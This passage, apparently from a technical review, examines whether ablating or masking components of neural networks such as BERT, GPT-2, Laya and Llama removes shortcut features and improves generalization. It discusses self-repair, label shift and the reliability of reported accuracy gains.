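conflicting color: (C − 1) / (C · (1 − ρ))

With 10 classes and ρ = 0.99, these weights are about 0.1 and 90, so one conflicting image counts as much as 891 matching ones. A second term in the loss penalises the network when an auxiliary classifier can predict the color from the network's internal state. The reweighting accounts for most of the improvement. Masks trained with neither term reached 91.9%, with the second term alone 91.1%, and with the reweighting alone 96.0%.

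The success with whole filters is a little surprising. Some of the same researchers had argued in *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) that masking whole units was unlikely to work, because information about a bias may be spread over many units that also serve the task. They expected masks over single weights to be more practical. The method in that paper was designed to use unbiased training data. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it on the biased digits instead, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%, so whether a mask helps or hurts can depend on the training data.

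Nahon and colleagues also describe when removing a bias should be harmful. Let φ be how strongly the model relies on the biased feature, from 0 to 1, and K how much the task really depends on that feature. In their simplified model, the error from doing without the feature is

error = K · (1 − φ)

Background color is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so K is 0 and removing information about it adds no errors. But a model has to match words to judge entailment, so K is above 0 for word overlap, and removing all information about overlap would add errors.

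BISE also fails when the network has learned little besides the shortcut, as expected if the mask removes a shortcut rather than training a new behaviour. When color matched the digit in 99.9% of training images, the ordinary network scored 10.0%, which is chance, so it had learned little or nothing about shape. The best mask raised this only to 15.7%. Fine-tuning the remaining weights with the reweighted loss then raised it to 60.5%. On another image task, where 99.5% of the training images matched the bias, the final mask gave no improvement (22.0% before, 21.9% after).

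De Moura Matos and colleagues tested one language model, a BERT trained to recognise toxic comments. As a shortcut, it relied on whether a comment mentioned a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender. The mask covered 46,848 neurons, mainly in the MLP layers, and excluded the attention heads. Accuracy on the worst group of comments rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, but only when the researchers used a validation set to pick the best mask from the training run. The final mask reached 67.9%, so more than half of the gain depended on that choice. The experiment is still good evidence that deleting whole neurons can reduce a language model's reliance on a shortcut. It doesn't test a shortcut like word overlap, where the misleading feature is also an input to the right answer.

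### Circuits that score higher than the full network

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger improvement, with accuracy gains of up to 56% from removing unstable components. For an image class such as "African crocodile", the method repeats an existing search for relevant components on 1,000 random subsets of 50 example images. It keeps only the components that the search selects in nearly every run, and doesn't train a mask by gradient descent. When a decision to keep or exclude a component passes this test, it is guaranteed to stay the same under small changes to the examples, which in the main image experiments means adding, removing or replacing one image. The guarantee covers which components belong to the circuit, but not whether removing components makes the network more robust.

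The accuracy figures don't establish that either. Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images assigned to that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full network scores 7%, the uncertified circuits 60% and the certified circuits 94%, a 56% relative increase over the uncertified ones. The full network has to choose the right class for any picture, whereas each circuit consists of components selected for the one class it is tested on. Without results on pictures of other classes, we can't tell how much of the 94% comes from recognition and how much from a bias toward one answer.

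The certified circuits also score 98% on ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of objects outside the network's classes, so a high score there can't mean that the circuit identified the object correctly.

The tests on GPT-2 small are fairer because the model must predict the right next word, but the gains are small. On familiar prompts, both kinds of circuit were always right. On unfamiliar prompts, the largest gain was from 85% to 91%, or six prompts out of 100. The researchers also reported whichever settings scored best on each test. The certified circuits used fewer connections, and their stability is useful for checking whether a circuit depends on a few chosen examples. None of these experiments measures reliance on a known shortcut.

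### Why the BERT results are compatible

The studies of masks differ in what they could delete, what they trained the mask to do and what data they used:

| Study | Unit (number of mask entries) | Training goal | Training data | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Heads and MLP layers (156) | Imitate the full model | MNLI | Worse as sparsity rises |
| Meissner and colleagues | Single weights (tens of millions) | Correct labels, with less weight on easy examples | MNLI | HANS from 62.0% to 68.7% |
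| Liu and colleagues, HANS experiment | Single weights (84 million) | Correct labels | MNLI and 30,000 HANS pairs | HANS near 100% |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues, toxic comments | Neurons (46,848) | Correct labels, with more weight on rare groups | Comments with bias labels | Worst group from 59.6% to 80.4% |

Bhaskar and colleagues trained their mask to imitate the full model, which explains much of the difference. That objective doesn't reward correcting the model's mistakes, and it slightly penalizes corrections that change an answer on the training data. The search's failure to find a subnetwork more robust than BERT is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially since Ahuja and colleagues got such different subnetworks from one model by changing the mask's training data.

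Ablating a single head, unlike learning a mask, involves no further training, so it cannot train a new behaviour. Removing head 0 in layer 4 cut BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps by about half. No result from a weight mask conflicts with this, because a mask can leave the head's word matching intact and change how later components use it.

Meissner and colleagues found that their masks deleted more weights in the early layers than in the late ones, and more in attention than in the MLP layers. They suggest that attention heads may play an important role in encoding bias, but they point out that early layers may just be easier to prune without losing accuracy. A head that has lost many of its weights may also still match words.

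Researchers could test this by ablating BERT's early word-matching heads in a model that already has a successful weight mask. If HANS accuracy fell sharply, the mask would have improved BERT by making better use of those heads. If accuracy stayed high, the mask would have uncovered or created a way to compare roles without them, and the case for removing the heads would be much stronger.

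## Is the shortcut held by a few components or spread over many?

Ablating the label heads made GPT-2 more robust, and ablating the early word-matching heads made BERT less robust. Ablation can also change very little, and that result is hard to interpret. The shortcut may also run through components that the researchers left in place, other components may make up for the missing ones, or the ablated components may have had nothing to do with the shortcut.

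### Option names in Laya

The best example of a widely spread shortcut is Laya's reliance on option names. Khan and colleagues blocked it by cutting attention to the names, but ablating heads worked much less well.

Their test pairs every option's name with another option's description, so a model using the shortcut picks the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. The full test has 951 questions of four types, about departments, topics, hardware failures and sentiment.

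The released version of Laya followed the name on 52.7% of these altered questions. Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples in which names and descriptions always agreed. Accuracy on questions with the original names rose from 69.9% to 86.4%, but the model now followed the name on 58.8% of the altered questions.

This fine-tuned model has 448 attention heads. The researchers mean-ablated each one in turn and measured the change in the name gap, which is the score of the option with the right name minus the score of the option with the right description. They ranked the heads on 80 questions about departments and topics. They then ablated the top heads together and tested the model on 160 questions about hardware failures and sentiment, which they had not used in the ranking. The accuracy column uses all four question types.

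| Heads ablated | Shortcut, top-ranked heads (%) | Shortcut, random heads (%) | Accuracy with original names, top-ranked heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| 20 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 87.2 |
| 40 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |

Ablating the ten highest-ranked heads lowered the shortcut rate by 8 points, while Khan and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 20. Ablating twenty lowered it by 10. The ranking did identify heads that contribute to the shortcut, since ablating ten random heads made almost no difference and ablating the ten lowest-ranked heads raised the rate to 82.5%. The shortcut became much weaker only when they ablated forty heads, which also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 16 points.

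No single head stood out. The largest effect any one head had on the shortcut rate was 8.8 points (7 of 80 questions), which is within the noise. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect of all the heads that promote the name, and the top twenty for 44%.

Attention patterns would have been a poor way to find these heads. Head 1 in layer 16 puts 74.8% of its attention on the option's own name, more than any other head, but it isn't among the twenty most important. Head 4 in layer 15 puts almost none there, yet ablating it has the second-largest effect. Across all 448 heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of ablation was 0.01.

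Ablating whole layers didn't work well either. The best result came from layer 12, where ablating all 16 heads lowered the shortcut rate from 66.9% to 54.7% across the four question types but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.3% to 85.0%.

In layer 16, blocking only the attention to names cut the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, but ablating all of the layer's heads did not lower it by even 5 points. This is probably because the heads also attend to the descriptions, so ablating them removes evidence on both sides and the effects mostly cancel. Laya's shortcut is spread over many heads, but it passes mainly between the name tokens and the marker tokens where Laya scores the options.

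Laya also reads the names more than once. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' states from a run with the original names into a run with the misplaced names. Doing this before layer 13 recovered less than 5% of the lost margin, because the markers then read the misplaced names again in layers 13 to 16. Copying the states of the names themselves at layer 8 recovered about 90%, because the markers had not yet read them.

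A shortcut can survive in a model that seems to have lost it. The researchers fine-tuned another version of Laya with extra examples in which names were meaningless or attached to the wrong descriptions. On a sample of 320 questions, it followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised this to 55.9%. The new training had mostly made the descriptions more influential, and the model was still reading the names in the same layers.

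### A suspicious head in an X-ray model

A null result from medical imaging is harder to explain. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied chest X-rays with text stamped in a corner, such as a hospital label. A classifier that relies on this text may do well at one hospital and fail at another. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens.

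One of the model's 144 attention heads, head 10 in layer 8, put at least twice as much attention on the top-left corner as on the lungs in 123 of 200 images. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77. This is good evidence that the text draws the head's attention.

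They next ablated the head in a classifier fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the 123 marked images and 5.2% of the others, so there was no sign that the ablation affected marked images more (p = 0.340). When they also ablated two other suspected heads, the diagnosis changed for 9.8% of the marked images and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the signal redundantly, in more heads than the three they found. That is possible, but they report only that painting over the text changes where the main head attends, not whether it changes the diagnosis. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the classifier isn't relying on the text in these images, and there is no shortcut for ablation to remove. There is also little evidence that the other two heads carry the signal. They were selected because their attention was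 focused, and neither puts more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, compared with 35% for the main head. The researchers may therefore have ablated the wrong components.

### Self-repair

A component that holds the shortcut can seem unimportant if later components partly restore the output after it is removed. Researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. When they ablated the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads did more of the copying.

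In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". For each attention layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the answer's score. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

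In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It would normally be at least as large, because ablation can also damage later components. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, which is the "Hydra effect" of the title. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less once the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

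These two kinds of response affect debiasing differently. For example, suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the shortcut's answer.

- **Backup:** a later head adds nothing while the first head works, but adds 2.1 when it is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by 0.9.
- **Erasure:** a later MLP layer cancels 70% of whatever the first head adds, so the head's net contribution is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. Ablating the head again lowers the score by 0.9.

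The ablation looks the same whether there is a backup or erasure. With a backup, most of the shortcut survives. With erasure, the ablation has removed the head's entire net contribution, and judging the head by its direct effect would overestimate its importance.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that after three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small were ablated, two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads also contributed, through a different mechanism.

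Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define

self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, though it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

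Rescaling can restore part of a removed head's effect without any compensation from other heads or MLP layers. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions become larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. In a classifier, rescaling should rarely change the answer, because it multiplies every label's score by the same factor. But it could mislead someone who judges a head's importance by the change in one label's score.

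Self-repair may be partly a by-product of how transformers normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing contribution instead of opposing it. They caution that such an extreme edit puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that unrelated mechanisms could produce the same response.

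The formula can also give a negative result for a helpful head, which means that later components do worse after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it is closer to what happened in BERT. They also observe informally that heads attending to the previous token don't seem to be self-repaired. BERT's heuristic core includes heads of this type. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in their model had large total effects and almost no direct effect. So self-repair is probably a bigger problem for finding late heads, such as those that write a label, than for finding early ones that supply information to the rest of the network.

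Redundancy is a problem mainly because many searches ablate one component at a time and discard those with little effect. Such a search would discard a shortcut head that has a good backup. It would also discard the backup, since ablating the backup alone changes nothing while the first head works.

### Telling the causes apart

A null result can therefore mean that the ablated component is the wrong one, that other components were already carrying the same signal, or that other components compensate only after the ablation. The table gives an invented example in which head A is the suspected head and head B is in a later layer. Each number is the score of the shortcut's label minus the score of the correct label, so the model is wrong whenever the number is positive. The better features always subtract 1 from this number.

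| Explanation | No ablation | A ablated | A ablated, B frozen | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong component (A adds 0, B adds 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Duplicated signal (each adds 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Compensation (A adds 3, and B adds 2.5 only when A is missing) | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

In all three cases, ablating head A alone leaves the answer wrong, and ablating both A and B corrects it. Correcting the answer by ablating both heads therefore doesn't show that the signal is redundant, because B alone might have carried it. Ablating only B identifies that case, because it corrects the answer while leaving A intact.

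To detect compensation, researchers can freeze B at its output from the normal run while they ablate A. If the drop is much larger with B frozen, B was compensating. They also need to check the scores, because accuracy would not show the fall from 2 to 0.5 when the signal is duplicated. Freezing every later component would be a mistake for an early head, such as one of BERT's word-matchers, because it would also block the paths through which the head normally acts.

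The harder problem is finding B when a model has hundreds of heads. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) describes one approach, used on video models with 384 heads. The researchers removed a random quarter of the heads at once, repeated this 3,000 times, and scored each head by the average loss in performance over the trials that removed it. Any two heads are removed together in about 6% of trials, or about 190 trials, so the score can reflect a head's importance even if it has a single backup. However, removing a quarter of the heads may disrupt the model in other ways.

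Ablating two groups of heads separately and then together can also show whether they back each other up. If each group can replace the other, ablating both should do more damage than the two separate ablations added together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In four models, the effects of ablating five of these heads and of ablating the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. One explanation is that the heads work in sequence, so disabling any step does much of the damage of disabling them all.

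Laya's heads may overlap in a similar way. The separate effects of its ten top-ranked heads on the name gap add up to 23.5, about three times the average gap of 7.5 on the same questions. If these effects were additive, ablating all ten heads should have reversed the average gap, but the shortcut rate on the held-out questions barely fell. The gap could also be larger on the held-out questions, and picking the top ten from 448 noisy measurements exaggerates their effects. Measuring the name gap on the original 80 questions with all ten heads ablated would show how much they overlap.

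## Do the findings carry over to larger language models?

Nearly all the evidence on word overlap comes from BERT and other small models. Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution in applying their results to models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may learn to generalize differently. Even their small models differed from one another. Ablating the core heads usually hurt RoBERTa less than BERT, and GPT-2 became slightly worse at the entailed HANS pairs late in training, for reasons the researchers could not yet explain.

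We know of no direct replication at 7 billion parameters, though one may exist. A larger model might also rely less on the shortcut to begin with, as Gemma-2-2B did in the SHIFT test. The available experiments on larger models use other tasks. They are most useful for judging one premise of the case for removal, that the model has better features to use instead of the shortcut.

### Pruning the most influential neurons

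Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) report the most striking gains at this size in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. They tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and removed some of the most influential neurons, whereas pruning usually removes the least influential. They theorize that some influential neurons produce confident answers by following rules that suited earlier data but fail on the current task.

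For each task, the method has four steps:

1. Pick ten examples at random from the task's training set.
2. Score every MLP neuron by how much it supports the model's top answer on those examples.
3. In one layer at a time, remove the highest-scoring 5% of neurons, then 10%, and so on up to 40%, and measure accuracy on the ten examples each time.
4. Keep the layer and the amount that gave the highest accuracy.

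The scores come from integrated gradients, a technique for dividing up credit for a network's output. Let w be a neuron's weight and M(αw) the score of the model's top answer when that weight is multiplied by α. Then

credit = w · ∫₀¹ M′(αw) dα = M(w) − M(0)

where M′ is the slope of M. The method turns the neuron up from zero to full strength in small steps and adds up the changes in the top answer's score. If the top answer scores 12.0 with the neuron and 11.4 without it, the neuron's credit is about 0.6. Ali and colleagues average this over the ten examples.

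The table gives their results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. NLI stands for natural language inference, MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and SST-2 and SST-5 are sentiment tasks. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and in Balanced COPA the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Task | No pruning | Random neurons removed | Top-scoring neurons removed |
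|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 59.34 | 59.30 | 61.03 |
| MMLU | 63.54 | 63.54 | 66.78 |
| SST-2 | 88.87 | 88.90 | 92.14 |
| SST-5 | 48.83 | 48.83 | 50.70 |
| BoolQ | 75.19 | 75.19 | 82.35 |
| Balanced COPA | 88.80 | 88.80 | 95.20 |

The other models also improved on every task. On BoolQ, five runs with different sets of ten examples averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the gains don't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Removing influential neurons from a large model can therefore make it more accurate.

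### Whether the pruned neurons carried a shortcut

A neuron gets high credit if it supports the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong and whatever the reason for it. The ranking therefore doesn't separate shortcuts from essential knowledge. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that pruning the top neurons in some layers makes the model worse. The accuracy search separates helpful prunings from harmful ones, but it needs labels, so their claim to work without labeled data is true only of the ranking.

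The search uses labels from the target task, so it is a small amount of training on that task. Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and with eight amounts to try in each there are 256 possible settings, so the labels contribute at most 8 bits of information. That is far too little to teach the model a new task, so in this respect the result is much stronger evidence than a trained mask over millions of weights. But 8 bits are enough to correct a simple tendency, such as answering "yes" too often.

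The BoolQ prompt could easily produce such a tendency. It reads "Is the answer to the question encapsulated in the passage?" and calls for a yes or a no, but the dataset's labels answer the question itself. A model that followed the prompt literally would answer "yes" whenever the passage contained the answer, even if that answer was "no". Pruning may have raised accuracy by changing how the model responds to this prompt. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" questions would help show whether it did, but the paper gives only overall accuracy.

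Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. If the influential neurons cause mistakes, examples the model gets wrong should help identify them. On BoolQ, however, pruning worked best (85.25% accuracy) with ten examples that Llama 3.1 already answered correctly and worst (79.81%) with ten that it got wrong. On SST-2, pruning with wrongly answered examples gave 87.50% accuracy, slightly below that of the unpruned model. Ali and colleagues suggest that mistakes have many causes, while confident correct answers reveal the spurious patterns more clearly. They may be right, but if they also used the same ten correct examples to choose the layer, the search that produced the best result had no errors to correct.

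Removing random neurons is a weak control because most neurons have little influence, and the control for BERT's heads has much the same problem. A better comparison would remove equally influential neurons from other layers, or run the same search over layers and amounts for random sets of neurons.

Balanced COPA is the most relevant of the six tasks because its designers tried to weaken the superficial cues that let a model pick an answer without reading the premise. A gain there is harder to attribute to better use of those cues. This evidence is weaker if the balancing covers only the 1,000 training questions and not the 500 test questions, and Ali and colleagues do not discuss which it covers. Llama 3.1 answers 32 more of the 500 test questions correctly, which is a substantial gain. Mistral 7B gains 11 and Qwen2.5 7B only 3, so these could be noise. Even a reliable gain could come from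 better adaptation to the prompt, which contains the odd instruction to choose "the most reasonable question" when the options are causes or effects.

None of the tests compares examples on which a known shortcut works with examples on which it fails. HANS would have been an obvious choice, since one of the tasks is natural language inference. Pruning also helped Llama 2 7B least on that task, raising its score from 63.11% to 63.78%, while full fine-tuning reached 90.07%, so pruning did not remove the model's main obstacle to doing the task well.

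### Heads that copy false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had an earlier and clearer success with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave it up to 40 labeled examples in a prompt and asked it to classify a new text. In some prompts, all the labels were consistently wrong, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. Copying the pattern in the examples, which works when the labels are right, then gives the wrong answer. With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were right.

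To see where the harm arose, the researchers decoded an answer from the residual stream after each layer, as if the network had ended there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong labels. It diverged around layers 13 and 14, and with wrong labels it then declined toward the output. On 13 of the 14 datasets, GPT-J's state after layer 16 gave better answers than the full model, so later layers overrode better answers that the output step could already read.

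Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. For a new text x, they scored each head by

score = (attention to labels of examples in x's class) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of other classes)

A high score means that the head attends to the labels of earlier texts of the same kind. The researchers computed this score on a toy dataset in which, for example, vegetables were labeled "sport". The five highest-scoring heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random sets of five heads this difference averaged −0.04.

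Setting those five heads to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were right. Ablating five random heads barely helped. The heads were identified on a toy dataset but the benefit appeared on real ones, which is good evidence that they function similarly across tasks. The effect was less consistent when only half of the labels were wrong, with the gap narrowing by 15% on average but widening on some datasets.

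The researchers also ablated all the attention heads in the later layers of three models. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Wrong labels, before | Wrong labels, after | Right labels, before | Right labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
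| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

The intervention helped GPT-J a great deal and GPT-2 XL somewhat, but it did not help the largest model. A result from one model is not enough to show that size was the cause. Halawi and colleagues found that decoding from an earlier layer helped in all 11 models they studied, including Llama 2 7B, but they ablated selected heads only in GPT-J. They suggest repeating the ablations with average outputs instead of zeros.

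This success resembles the one with actor names in GPT-2. In both cases, the harmful heads are late in the network, and the model has another source for the right answer. Here, that source is what it learned about words like "positive" during pretraining. Halawi and colleagues checked this by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. With wrong examples, decoding from earlier layers then did no better than chance. The letters have no prior connection to sentiment, so a model that ignores the examples can't tell which letter is correct.

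### Arithmetic without an algorithm to fall back on

A model may also lack a better method because it relies entirely on heuristics for a task. Arithmetic has a simple, fully reliable method that a model might have learned. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a method in four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, but found what they call a "bag of heuristics" instead.

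They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and first located the components that affect the answer by replacing their outputs with outputs from other arithmetic problems. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of Llama 3 8B produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. Within each of those MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answer.

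Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the arithmetic problem. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers defined a set of these patterns and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one.

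A few crude rules can together determine an exact answer. Suppose one rule favors results between 150 and 180, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, satisfies all three. Without the rule about the last digit, ten numbers from 152 to 179 would be tied. The three rules together make up the correct method, so none of them is a mistaken shortcut that hides it.

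The ablations support this account. When the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still solved most of the affected sums, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer. For each sum, the researchers therefore also removed the neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

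They repeated the second test on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version, starting with the earliest one that could do arithmetic well. So they found no sign that the model had used a different method earlier in training, or that another method could take over when the heuristics failed.

These results undermine the premise that removing a heuristic exposes something better. They also resemble BERT's dependence on its early heads, because neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write features for later layers to use instead of promoting an answer directly. The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a heuristic that overrides the right answer, either. Sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct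 answer slightly less support in total, so removing some of them would probably make the model less accurate.

However, these results cover only arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic themselves. They also caution that models which read numbers digit by digit may work differently. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the schoolbook method of working column by column hard to apply. Their tests would also have missed an algorithm that used the same neurons as the heuristics, because it would have failed along with them. And arithmetic may offer models unusually few alternatives to heuristics. GPT-J, one of the four models they studied, did have a better answer available when Halawi and colleagues removed the heads that copied false labels.

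### Content and abstraction in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, come closer to comparing a shortcut with a better rule, and they use more recent models. Each of their questions describes a simple event and offers two outcomes. In one question, soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove, so the soup should get colder. People and models tend to answer "warmer", as they would if they associated stoves with hot soup. The wording affects the answers even when the logic stays the same. When the question was about coffee on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew.

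The researchers sorted the attention heads of Google's Gemma 4 12B and 14 other models by what the heads respond to. For each question, they wrote three variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as a painting to a mountain, and three that changed the relation the answer depends on, such as "north of" to "south of". They then estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if one head's output came from a variant instead of the original. A head is content-sensitive if changing the irrelevant details has the larger effect, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation does.

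They zeroed increasing numbers of the top heads of each type, up to half of all the heads in the model, and compared the results with zeroing five random draws of other heads. They mainly measured how well the model's preferences correlated with human accuracy. Ablating content-sensitive heads lowered this correlation much more than ablating random or abstraction-sensitive heads, both in Gemma and across the 15 models together. The same happened with a new set of questions that differed only in irrelevant details.

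A model can correlate less with people because it avoids common human errors, as two models stronger than Gemma, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, did. They were right 87% and 90% of the time, compared with 71% for people and 61% for Gemma. Accuracy is the important outcome for debiasing. If content-sensitive heads were suppressing a sound abstract method, removing them should make the model right more often.

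The accuracy results give little support to that idea. The researchers measured accuracy as the average margin in favor of the right answer. Across the 15 models, this margin was 0.26 lower after ablating content-sensitive heads than after ablating random ones, and 0.27 lower than after ablating abstraction-sensitive ones. Both differences are only a little over twice their standard errors. Gemma 4 12B was an exception, since its margin was 0.65 higher after ablating content-sensitive heads than after ablating random ones. But its margin was higher still after ablating abstraction-sensitive heads, the opposite of what we would expect if those heads carried the better rule.

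The heads' locations may explain part of the pattern. Content-sensitive heads in Gemma tend to be in earlier layers, where an ablation disturbs more of the network, while the random heads came from all layers. Later heads are also more prone to self-repair, which could make the abstraction-sensitive ones look less important than they are. The ranking also relies on each head's direct contribution to the answer, so a head that works mainly through later components, as BERT's word-matchers probably do, could get a low score. Studdiford and Lupyan found that direct contributions agreed closely with the effects of ablating single heads, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

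The averages also combine questions on which the obvious association gives the right answer with questions on which it misleads. An ablation could help on the soup-on-the-table question and hurt on the soup-on-the-stove question, and neither change would be visible in the overall margin. Gemma's 61% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have had little abstract competence to uncover. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 would be better candidates, but Studdiford and Lupyan studied only those models' outputs, so they could not test whether the better answers depend on more abstract components.

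## How to tell whether an ablation has made a model more robust

An ablation can raise accuracy on bias-conflicting examples without making the model better at the task. The usual reason is label shift, where the model gives one answer more often and another less often, regardless of which is correct.

Suppose a model classifies pairs that all have complete word overlap, half of them entailed. It gets 95% of the entailed pairs right and 25% of the non-entailed ones. After an ablation, it gets 70% and 50%. Accuracy has doubled on the pairs where the shortcut fails, but average accuracy over all the pairs is still 60%. In each half, the model has switched 25 of every 100 answers from "entailed" to "not entailed", so it has made as many new mistakes as it has corrected. A model that had merely become more reluctant to answer "entailed" would show the same pattern.

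### Label shift in GPT-2

The GPT-2 experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues show how easily a shift can be mistaken for generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on MNLI, but its accuracy on HANS exceeded 30% for only one kind of non-entailed pair, the if-clauses. They also tested two kinds of entailed pair, the similar pairs with "since" and pairs whose premise contains a relative clause. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the rows for pruned models are averages over 12 subnetworks.

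| Version of GPT-2 | MNLI | If-clause (not entailed) | "Since" clause (entailed) | Relative clause (entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.0 | 47.4 | 88.8 | 100.0 |
| Pruned to 40% sparsity | 79.4 | 26.9 | 92.0 | 98.1 |
| Pruned to 60% sparsity | 75.5 | 33.9 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Without layer 1, head 0 | 81.2 | 34.5 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Without layer 4, head 9 | 81.4 | 34.5 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
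| Without layer 4, head 11 | 80.9 | 54.5 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Without layer 5, head 5 | 80.7 | 57.6 | 85.1 | 99.5 |

Going from 40% to 60% sparsity raised GPT-2's accuracy on if-clauses by 7 points, and one subnetwork at 60% sparsity beat the full model on them, with 51.9%. But average accuracy on the two entailed kinds fell by 12 and 13 points. Accuracy on if-clauses and "since" clauses together fell from 59.5% to 56.9%, compared with 68.1% for the full model. Someone who looked only at the if-clauses would wrongly conclude that heavier pruning helps GPT-2 generalize.

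Removing a single head can make the model answer "entailed" more or less often, as the last four rows show. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-2's heads implement a simple rule for spotting contradiction and others implement one for spotting entailment. Removing a contradiction head would then make the model answer "entailed" more often, and removing an entailment head would do the opposite. As this account predicts, accuracy on "since" clauses mostly moves in the opposite direction from accuracy on if-clauses, but by much less. The account doesn't explain why the sparser subnetworks vary so much on entailed pairs when no single head has a large effect on those pairs.

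### Telling a shift from better judgment

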